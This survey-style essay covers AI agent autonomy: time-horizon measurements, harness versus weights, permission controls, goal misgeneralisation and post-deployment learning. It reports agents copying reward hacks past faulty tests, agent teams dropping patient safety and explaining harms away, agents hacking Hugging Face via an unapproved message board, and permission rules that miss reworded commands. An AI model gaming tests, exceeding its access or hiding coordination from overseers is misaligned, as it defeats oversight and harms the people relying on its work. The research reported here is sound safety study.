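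Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. In January, Cotra expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and put 40 hours near the top of the likely range.

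METR states that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code more quickly and look fewer things up. An agent five times as fast as a person would finish a task that takes the person 40 hours in 8 hours. An agent can also run for far longer than a person would need to do the same work. If it checks a mailbox every ten minutes for a month, it runs for about 720 hours, but each check would take a person a minute. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

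A horizon also doesn't measure how long people leave an agent alone. METR's agents work with nobody to consult and no real consequences. Anthropic compared Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours with the 99.9th percentile turn in its own data, about 42 minutes, and suggested that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. It also warned that the two numbers are not directly comparable. Much of the gap could disappear if the agent does five hours of human work in under an hour. Most turns last less than a minute, which better supports Anthropic's suggestion, though many of those turns may have been small jobs.

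Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 AI systems and finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

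Metavert reports that on tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate.

METR's results may not carry over to ordinary work. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that software can check, and agents do worse on messier tasks. It also compares agents with people who are new to the project, and a professional who already knows the code might need much less time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long on METR's scale as in OpenAI's internal figures, and 41 times as long as in Google's. Naam derived the METR-scale horizons from another index of capability, so the exact ratios depend on the conversion.

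The November update also included work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and OpenAI has acknowledged a similar gap on judgement-heavy work in its own data, as Faisal reports. An agent doing such work has no equivalent of the failing test for the year 2000, so it has much less feedback to correct itself with.

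### Rating autonomy from the code

Measuring turn lengths or time horizons requires running the agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried reading the agent's code instead. They examined the part of the harness that passes text between models, tools and users in ten applications that developers had built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. Three researchers rated each application on five attributes.

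| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Any code the model writes |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing | A sealed container on the computer | Both the internet and the computer itself |
| Orchestration | Fixed order of steps | Flexible order, limited number of rounds | No limit on rounds |
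| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user on when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

A single setting often determines a system's autonomy rating. In AutoGen, for example, each agent's human_input_mode parameter can be set to "always", "terminate" or "never". Similar settings control whether the agent can run code, whether it does so inside a container and how many rounds it may take.

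In seven of the ten applications, the agents never consult the user, which earned those applications the highest rating in the human involvement category. Eight of the ten could run arbitrary code. The raters' overall agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was highest for orchestration, at 0.67, and lowest for actions, at 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools that don't appear in the framework's settings.

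Most of the applications kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, so the framework's developers influenced the autonomy of products they may never have seen. One application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that runs code inside a container.

The method is cheap, and it can identify a risky design before anyone runs it. But even a clear setting can be misleading, since an agent set to "always" may continue after a delay if its developer has configured an automatic reply. In systems with several agents, such as the application Dream Team, one agent may consult the user while the others do not. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. The answer probably depends on what the agent could do between approvals.

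Their ratings also leave out the model. Given identical code and permissions, one agent might stop to ask about an ambiguous request while another guesses and carries on. Anthropic trains Claude to ask in such cases, so some of the pauses in Anthropic's data come from the model's weights and could not be found by inspecting the surrounding code.

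## Which behaviour comes from training and which from the deployment

Everything an agent does comes from its weights and its harness together. Guo and colleagues write this as

A = ⟨M, H⟩

where A is the agent, M the model and H the harness. They divide the harness into six parts: what the model can observe, what goes into its context, the loop that calls it, the actions it can take, the files and other state it can store, and the checks on its work.

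Someone who wants to change an agent's behaviour still has to know whether to change its training or its deployment, because new permissions will not make a model better at reading error messages and retraining will not give it access to a database.

### What each side supplies

Training supplies skills and learned dispositions. The deployment supplies the goal, the tools, the authority, the budget and the rule for when to stop. For the coding agent that repairs tests overnight, the division looks like this:

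| Ingredient | Comes from | In the overnight job |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Training | Working out from an error message which function is wrong |
| Learned dispositions | Training | Asking about an unclear request instead of guessing |
| Goal | Deployment | Fix failing tests and leave the changes for review |
| Tools | Deployment | A file editor and a command line |
| Authority | Deployment | Permission to edit one project but not to publish it |
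| Budget | Deployment | A limit on steps, time or cost |
| Stopping rule | Deployment | End the run when the model requests no tool |

Some of these are less clear-cut than the table suggests. The harness applies the stopping rule, but the weights influence how many rounds the run lasts. The programmer writes the goal, but training affects how the model interprets it. For example, an agent told to stop a test from failing might delete the test, which meets the goal only in a narrow sense.

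### Changing one and keeping the other

To find out where a behaviour comes from, researchers can change the harness while keeping the weights fixed, then change the weights while keeping the harness fixed. If an agent stops sending emails when its email tool is removed, and every other model sends them in the original harness, the behaviour came from the deployment.

Most cases are harder than this, because the effect of one change can depend on the other. A full test therefore needs two sets of weights, w₁ and w₂, and two harnesses, h₁ and h₂, in all four combinations. Let Q be the average score of each combination. Then compute

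D = [Q(w₁, h₁) − Q(w₁, h₂)] − [Q(w₂, h₁) − Q(w₂, h₂)]

The first bracket is the difference the harness makes to one model's score, and the second is the difference it makes to the other's. If D is zero, the effects of training and the harness add up, and it makes sense to ask how much each contributes. If D is large, the harness's effect depends on the model, so no particular share of the score can be credited to training, just as no particular share of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

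Customers of a commercial model can run only a rough version of this test. They can switch to another model, but the two models will differ in many ways at once.

### Two reasons for an agent to pause

Suppose the overnight agent stops before deleting a folder, and the programmer finds a question waiting in the morning. Training may have made a question the model's most likely output in that situation, or the model may have output the delete command, which the harness then held until someone approved it. The two pauses could look much the same on the screen. Using a different model might remove the pause that came from training, but the harness would still block a delete command. Removing the approval rule would remove only the pause that came from the harness.

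Anthropic's documentation of permissions in Claude Code makes the same distinction. The software, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Instructions in the prompt influence what the model tries to do, but they do not change what the software allows. Users can write rules that deny an action, require approval for it or allow it. The software checks them in that order and applies the first match, so a narrow exception cannot override a broad ban. A ban on a whole tool removes it from the model's context, while a ban on certain commands leaves the tool available and blocks those commands when the model tries to use them.

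A written instruction such as "ask before you delete anything" belongs to the deployment, because the programmer can change it in a minute, but its effect depends on how well training has taught the model to follow instructions.

The two kinds of pause also fail in different ways. A trained habit of asking can cover situations that nobody thought to list, but the model may sometimes go ahead without asking. A rule applies every time, but only to what it matches. In Anthropic's example, a rule that blocks commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code to a shared copy of the project, misses the same command with an option between the two words. The company warns that such a rule is not a security boundary. For firmer protection, it recommends a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network however the model words its command.

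The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code is both part of the harness and a trained model, so a pause that comes from the deployment can still depend on the classifier's training.

### An agent trained for one runtime and run in another

*Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (May, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested all four combinations. Its agents act by writing short Python programs, which can call tools. In a "persistent" runtime, variables from one program remain available to the next. In a "stateless" runtime, the software wipes them after every turn but keeps progress on the task.

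In the main task, the agent must choose the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. It can learn an item's properties only by inspecting it with a tool, so it needs to keep a record of what it has inspected. The researchers generated worked solutions to 1,000 such problems in each runtime and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on each set. They then tested both copies in both runtimes on the same 25 new problems. The score is the value of the chosen items divided by the best possible value. They also varied how many tool calls one program could make before the software cut it off.

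| Trained in | Tested in | Score with up to 80 calls per turn | Score with up to 25 calls per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Persistent | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Persistent | Stateless | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Stateless | Persistent | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Stateless | Stateless | 0.51 | 0.26 |

Each copy did better in the runtime it had trained for, so which runtime was better depended on the weights. The copy with stateless training scored less than half as much when the runtime kept its variables, although having them should, if anything, have made the task easier. With the lower limit, D is (0.66 − 0.07) − (0.12 − 0.26) = 0.73, where the maximum possible score is 1.

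The drop to 0.07 happened because a habit learned in the persistent runtime failed in the stateless one. During training, the agent had learned to inspect many items in one long loop and store the results in a variable. In the stateless runtime, the limit of 25 calls interrupted the loop, the software wiped the half-finished record, and the agent started again from the list of items. It made 681 inspections on average, 96% of them repeats, and ran out of turns on 23 of the 25 problems. With a limit of 80 calls, the loop fitted into one turn and the agent did fairly well, but it used 4.4 times as many tokens as in the persistent runtime.

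The researchers also tried to repair the harness. When they let the variables survive an interrupted turn, the agent recovered only 17% of the lost score, because it still started over. When they told it which variables had survived, it started over on 31% of the turns after an interruption, down from 86%, but its score did not improve. The prompt still included a statement that the runtime had reset everything, which may have contributed. Even so, a habit in the weights can persist after the harness fault that exposed it is fixed.

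Lowering the limit widened the gap in versions based on Mistral and Llama models as well as Qwen. It did not widen the gap when agents had to work out a hidden rule, because the short programs they wrote never reached the limit. The study also does not isolate the effect of memory, since each runtime came with its own instructions and the stateless training examples were about 2.3 times as long.

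### Improving the weights and the harness together

If a model learns habits that suit its harness, it makes sense to develop the two together. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, using a coding model of 9 billion weights. While the model practised repairing bugs through reinforcement learning, two other models studied its attempts. One wrote "skills" for it, short explanations of when and why a repair strategy works, without the code. The other proposed new tools and hooks. A hook is a small program that responds to events during a run, for example by warning the agent that a test has failed. The software kept a proposed change only if it raised the share of attempts that succeeded or the share usable for training, and lowered neither.

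After training, the researchers removed the skills and tested the model in both the original harness and the improved one. They did the same with a second model that had trained with similar skills but always in the original harness. These are the shares of bugs each one fixed on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Original harness | Improved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the original harness | 52.2% | 54.2% |
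| Trained while the harness improved | 52.8% | 57.6% |

The two models are 0.6 percentage points apart in the original harness and 3.4 points apart in the improved one, so most of the second model's advantage seems to come from using the new tools well. Removing those tools, without changing the model's weights, lowered its score by 4.8 points here and by 7.7 points on a set of bugs in several programming languages.

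The skills worked differently, because guidance that began as text in the context changed the model's weights during training. A model trained without the skills scored 47.8% in the original harness, while the one trained with them scored 52.2% after their removal.

Not all guidance carried over in this way. When the researchers supplied hints that came close to the answer, the model succeeded more often during training but scored only 45.4% without the hints, below the model that had never had help. The hints had let it skip much of finding the relevant code and deciding what to change. A high score during training can therefore come from help in the context, and only testing the model without that help shows how much it has learned.

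Tang and colleagues trained each version once, on one base model and only for software repair, so a difference as small as 0.6 points means little. The second model's extra benefit from the improved harness was statistically significant when they combined three sets of bugs.

### Alignment and authority

Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that a model carries its alignment with it, whereas its authority depends on how people deploy it. Alignment here means how well a model's learned goals and dispositions fit what people want from it. In their view, even a perfectly aligned agent needs limits on its authority.

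Oswal and Cadeddu give the example of a customer-support agent that decides to email a summary to another company. The model chooses the recipient and writes the text, so nobody could have listed this exact action in advance. Before the email goes out, the agent has to get permission from a separate program. The program confirms the agent's identity, compares the action and its details with the company's policy, and blocks anything the policy does not allow. It also checks at every request whether someone has switched the agent off. Oswal and Cadeddu consider checks inside the agent's own process the weakest kind, because a single fault or hurried update can disable both the agent and its safeguard.

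An outside check delays every action, and if it breaks down, every agent that depends on it has to stop. Oswal and Cadeddu think simpler checks inside the process are enough for an agent with a short, fixed list of actions and no outsiders to satisfy. Both work for Aurite AI, which is building a system of this kind, and they present reasons for its design rather than measured results. They openly report its failures, including a verification program that verified nothing for fifty days while its status showed it as ready.

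The distinction is valid even without their product. A model with good judgement still needs permission to spend a company's money, and the company does not improve that judgement by taking away the model's access to the money.

One objection is that the division between model and harness keeps changing. Guo and colleagues describe a trend they call internalisation, in which developers train planning, tool use, verification and recovery from errors into the weights. Some features already depend on both training and deployment. For example, the user's choice of how much Nemotron 3 Ultra reasons at inference is part of the deployment, but the model responds to that setting because NVIDIA trained it to. On this view, any list of which behaviour comes from training and which from deployment will go out of date as the engineering changes.

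The objection is right about skills and habits, but these can also move from the model to the harness. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the model ran fewer tests as training went on, even though it had a testing tool and reminders to use it. The helper model then changed the harness so that the tool that prepares a finished repair ran the relevant tests automatically, and testing no longer depended on the model's choice.

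An agent's authority, by contrast, comes from its deployment. Training could make a model extremely unlikely to request a payment, but the bank's software checks whether a request has valid credentials, not what is in the model's weights. However much of the harness developers train into the model, somebody still has to decide which credentials the agent gets.

### A goal that fitted only the training levels

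Limits on authority matter less if a model's good dispositions hold wherever it works. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave an early reason to doubt that they do. It describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin, worth 10 points, was the only reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

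They called this goal misgeneralisation. It happens when an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little of the intended reward R, because it appears to be pursuing a different reward R′. To make "pursuing" more precise, they compare two explanations of the recorded behaviour τ:

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The left side is the probability of the behaviour if the agent is optimising a reward, averaged over many possible rewards. The right side is its probability if the agent is following an arbitrary policy. If the left side is larger and the intended reward is low, the agent has kept its skill but has the wrong goal.

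This can happen when something easier to learn accompanies the reward throughout training. In CoinRun, going right always led to the coin, so an agent could score equally well whether its goal was to go right or to get the coin. In another game, the agent earned points only by opening chests, which required keys. It trained on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

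More varied training greatly improved the result, even when the coin was placed randomly in only 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level went on to find them anywhere.

A success rate alone can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

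One remedy is to let the agent ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found that this improved performance, but when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Its internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all. A trained habit of asking has the same weakness, because it works only if the model can recognise that something is wrong.

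A programmer can tell a language model the goal in words, which was not possible with the CoinRun agent. But the model's training can contain the same ambiguity. In most coding tasks, fixing the problem and passing the tests go together, so a model could learn to aim at either, and ordinary use would not reveal which. A task with a faulty test would separate the two aims.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

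Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents that kind of task. In each programming problem, one test required a wrong answer, so no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular test inputs and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, setting the design and predictions before each one. Vaid kept the weights the same and changed only the surroundings.

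When agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record that showed their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. When the record included an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Even one sentence changed how often agents cheated. When Vaid told single agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 out of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, and with an empty record, 4 out of 68 did.

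Changing the model in the same surroundings also had a large effect. With gpt-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the record held no accepted cheat, and 86% did when it held one. With gpt-5.6-terra, the rates were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. An accepted cheat in the record therefore increased cheating only in some models, and Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may be part of the reason. Vaid also cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than one of OpenAI's, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

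After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% for fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes. So most of the influence came from the conversation itself and was lost without it, as one would expect if the weights had not changed.

Agents may copy the cheat because the "accepted" label works as a kind of permission, or because the cheat gives them a method that passes. Both seem to play a part. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which suggests that permission matters, but most agents still copied. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

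A warning from an honest teammate helped much more before the system had accepted the cheat. After the system accepted it, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

These rates are not estimates for ordinary work, because every task had a faulty test that an honest agent could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

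### The same model alone and in a team

Teams can also behave worse when no agent cheats. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

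The two goals were incompatible. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and the teams were more likely to sacrifice safety. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender had to balance limiting misinformation against page views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So testing a model alone, or in a team on one task, does not reliably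 predict how a team will behave on another task.

The likely reason is diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists also see in human groups. The manager divided the project into eight parts and gave one to each programmer. Teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program as a whole. When an agent noticed that the program was missing patients, the team was less likely to try to fix it, and agents sometimes explained the problem away or left it to others. Across the models, the single agent's average score was 24 points higher than the team's. The difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This adjustment cannot prove the cause, and it relied on another AI model to identify these behaviours from the transcripts.

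Changes to the team's organisation provide stronger evidence. Group chats and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification from the manager brought the gain to 32 points.

It is often good for an agent to keep to its assigned task, since one that goes beyond it can do damage. The patients' safety is part of the task when a single agent is responsible for the whole program, but when a manager splits the work into eight parts, the same disposition can leave no agent looking after it. The result could improve without changing the weights, because the most reliable remedy included giving one agent more authority.

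Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. They also treated the single agent's choice between safety and cost as the standard. That standard seems reasonable when a missed case is fatal but would be harder to justify for less serious trade-offs.

### Autonomy before deployment

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes chief executive Sam Altman calling it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unapproved shared message board.

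OpenAI was still testing these models, so the agents had autonomy before any product launch. Evaluations and the agent loops in reinforcement learning also use a harness that gives the model a goal, tools, a budget and some access to computers. The conditions this section has attributed to deployment are therefore present whenever a harness runs a model. If a company sets firm limits on an agent's access only at release, the agent may already have worked for a long time without them.

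## Learning after deployment

A company normally stops updating a model's weights when it releases the model, but an agent built on that model can still learn during use. How much the agent adapts, and for how long, depends on whether it stores what it learns in the current session's context, in memory files, in the harness or in the weights.

### One correction in four places

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, write the state of a deployed agent as (θ, M). The weights are θ, and M is whatever else persists from one task to the next, such as saved notes or skills. The agent attempts task t once, receives one piece of feedback and may then change its state:

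(θₜ, Mₜ) = U(θₜ₋₁, Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ)

Hₜ is the record of every task so far, with the agent's attempts and the feedback on them, and U is the learning procedure. If U always returns the same θ and M, the agent learns nothing from one task to the next. The state excludes the context of the current task because that context disappears when the session ends unless U saves something from it.

Suppose a programmer notices the coding agent editing files in a folder called "reports". The programmer explains that a script regenerates those files every night, so the agent should change the template instead.

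| Where the correction goes | What it does | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The model reads it at every later call in the session | When the session ends, or a summary of the history leaves it out |
| Memory file | The harness loads a note at the start of each session on this project | When someone deletes the note, or the model does not follow it |
| Harness | A new rule blocks edits to the folder, whatever the model requests | When someone removes the rule, or the agent makes the edit in a way the rule does not match |
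| Weights | Training makes the model more likely to edit the template, with no note to remind it | When later training undoes the change |

The first three affect only this programmer's work. A change to the weights could affect every project and, if customers share the model, every customer, including one whose "reports" folder people do edit by hand. A single correction would barely change a large model, so a developer would need many similar ones. The programmer can read and delete a note or a rule, but nobody can identify the weights that hold this one lesson.

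Researchers once used "continual learning" to mean only changes to a model's weights. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) also includes changes to the harness.

### What a chatbot keeps from a conversation

A chatbot can apply a correction immediately, and may use the user's name a week later, because the information is in its context. Many people mistakenly attribute these effects to changes in the model's weights as they talk to it. During a conversation, the software sends the earlier messages to the model again with each new one. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that, between conversations, the memory features of products such as ChatGPT and Claude summarise past chats into a profile and insert it at the start of the next chat. The article compares the model to a patient who cannot form new memories and relies on a notebook.

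A conversation can still affect the weights of a later model. The company may keep logs and ratings, select some as training data, fine-tune a new version, test it and release it. OpenAI, for example, lists users among the sources of GPT-5.4's training data. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that training and use remain separate throughout this cycle. A correction from March might influence a model released in September, but it does not change the model that received it. Whether a particular conversation is used depends on the company's terms and the user's settings.

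### Learning with fixed weights

Most systems that learn after deployment leave the model's parameters (θ) unchanged and update its memory (M). CASCADE, a method from May 2026, stores past cases and retrieves successful ones as examples for later tasks. Across 16 tasks, it raised average success by 20.9% over zero-shot prompting, which gives the model no examples. *Learning on the Job* (2026) used verdicts on the agent's work and later corrections. With this feedback, Mistral Large succeeded on the first try 2.6 times as often as it did with a fixed store of documents.

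IBM has put agent memory into a commercial product. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes software that extracts one to three short lessons from each run and merges them into guidelines. With all 191 guidelines, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 9.5 percentage points more of the tasks on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps. The researchers concluded that the right amount of memory depends on the model, and that strong models keep improving as the list of guidelines grows.

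Constant learning after deployment is not always worthwhile. *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* (2026) was meant to show that an agent does better if software keeps adjusting its prompt, tools and memory during use, but in 4,620 attempts at 120 tasks, a prompt that software had optimised once, in advance, consistently did as well or better. The harness allowed so many adjustments that a day's attempts were too few to find the good ones. The researchers still recommend learning during use when the tasks change enough to make a fixed prompt outdated.

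Changes to a harness can also break things that used to work. A new memory may push a more useful one out of the context, for example, or a revised skill may call a tool in the wrong way. Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, call this harness-level forgetting. In their system, a model proposes a change to the harness after seeing how a task went, and a separate check accepts it only if the new harness is valid and

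Δ ≥ δ and D ≤ B

Δ is the improvement on the current task, and δ is the smallest improvement that counts. D is the number of earlier examples that the old harness solved and the new one fails, and B is the largest D the check allows. Suppose the old harness solves 16 of 20 earlier examples and the new one solves 17, but two of the original 16 now fail. D is then 2, so if B is 0, the check rejects the change even though the total went up.

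They tested both extremes with the model Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Forgetting is the average drop, across the earlier kinds of task, from the best score on each to the final score.

| Harness | Final average success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 47.1% | None |
| Evolving, no losses allowed (B = 0) | 61.7% | 2.6 points |
| Evolving, any losses allowed | 63.0% | 10.9 points |

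Ignoring old tasks raised overall performance by only 1.3 points and caused about four times as much forgetting. MemRL, an existing method that manages only the agent's memories, reached 60.7% with 1.8 points of forgetting, so most of the benefit here may come from memory alone. The advantage over a fixed harness was larger in Minecraft, where the evolving harness completed all 50 tasks in a sequence and the fixed one got stuck at 15.

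### Catastrophic forgetting

When learning changes a network's weights, the network can forget what it learned before. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989 as catastrophic interference, and most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks, and training on a new task adjusts them to reduce error on that task even if error on the old ones rises.

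A model with two weights is enough to show how learning a new task can make a model worse at an old one. Suppose the model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has learned task A, where the input (1, 0) should give 1, with weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. It is then trained only on task B, where the input (1, 1) should give 3. The model's output is 1, which is too low. Because both inputs are 1, gradient descent raises both weights equally, until w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The model now gets task B right, but its output for task A is 2. The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 would have solved both tasks, but training did not find them because it included no examples from task A to keep w₁ at 1. Mixing old examples into the new training, which is called replay, would have led to those weights.

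Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, looked for this effect in models small enough to run on a laptop. They trained each model on three tasks in sequence, with 500 examples per task and no replay. The models first learned to classify statements by central banks, then to answer school science questions, and finally to do arithmetic. The training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

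| Model | Average on all three tasks before | Average after | Change on the first two tasks since learning each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.4% | 32.0% | −19.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.5% | 48.5% | −5.2 points |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 38.0% | 59.1% | +3.0 points |

Training raised Gemma's accuracy on the bank statements from 22% to 55%, but later training on science lowered it to 31%. On average, Llama forgot a little and Qwen forgot nothing, although all three models had the same training. Forgetting was not the only problem, since training on arithmetic made every model worse at arithmetic, perhaps because the examples contained only the final number and the models stopped working through the sums. The study shows that the danger varies a great deal, but it tested only three very small models on three tasks, so it doesn't show how large models would be affected.

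Storing lessons as text does not prevent forgetting either. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on a sequence of tool use, finance and biology tasks. A method that rewrites the prompt raised the model's finance score sharply, then lost almost all of the gain during the biology stage. Only one method finished with all three scores at or above their starting level. It trains the weights while pulling the model's answers towards those of its previous version.

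A model can also retain facts it should replace. The same study gave models facts from Wikipedia that had changed since their training, and some methods failed to replace the old ones. Reinforcement learning handled these updates best but was sensitive to errors in the rewards.

### Notes, weights or both

Whether keeping notes or updating weights works better seems to depend on how similar the next task is to the last. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments, including a single software project and a single database. They scored the agent's first attempts at each task before it could learn from them. It succeeded 28.8% of the time without any learning, 49.4% with records of earlier attempts in its context, and 51.6% when its weights were also updated with GRPO.

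With the records in its context, the agent looked fewer things up because it was already familiar with the environment, but it often did not inspect the current problem or check its result. GRPO training restored some of this checking. The extra 2.2 points are a small gain for the amount of training required, though the habit of checking may be worth more than the score reflects.

On unfamiliar problems, training the weights helped much more. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, used puzzles in which the solver must discover the rule that turns one grid of colours into another. Every demonstration and every wrong answer has a cost. After 200 puzzles, the researchers stopped all learning and measured how much of the usual cost the experience saved:

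S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

U is the cost with the experience and U₀ the cost with the learner's state wiped before each puzzle.

| What Qwen3.5-9B kept | Saving on new puzzles with familiar rules | Saving on puzzles with new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations it had paid for | 37% | −1% |
| A program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| Updated weights | 57% | 29% |

The notes Qwen wrote for itself saved nothing, even on familiar rules. But the updated weights came from imitating a stronger model, which had expert guidance, rather than from Qwen learning on its own. The researchers' attempts to train it by reinforcement learning failed.

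Fast-Slow Training, described in *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), changes a model's prompt quickly and its weights slowly. So far it has been used only to train models before release. Before each set of six weight updates, a second model reads the attempts of the model being trained, criticises them and proposes better prompts. Software keeps several prompts that suit different problems, and reinforcement learning then trains the weights using those prompts. Lessons that matter only for the current task can stay in the prompts, so fewer have to be stored in the weights.

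The method reached the best score of ordinary reinforcement learning in a third as many steps on two kinds of task, and about 1.4 times as fast on mathematics. It also kept the model closer to its starting point. The researchers measured the distance as KL divergence, which compares the probabilities p that the trained model gives with the original model's probabilities q:

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

If the original model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, and the trained model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the divergence is about 0.51. It is 0 if the probabilities haven't changed. At the same score, Fast-Slow Training produced up to 70% less divergence.

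Models that had changed less during earlier training were better at learning the next task. In one test, the training switched tasks every 200 steps. On the second task, predicting what a program will output, ordinary reinforcement learning improved only from 18.5% to 21.1%, while Fast-Slow Training reached 39.8%. After a long run on mathematics, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning could barely learn a fact-checking task.

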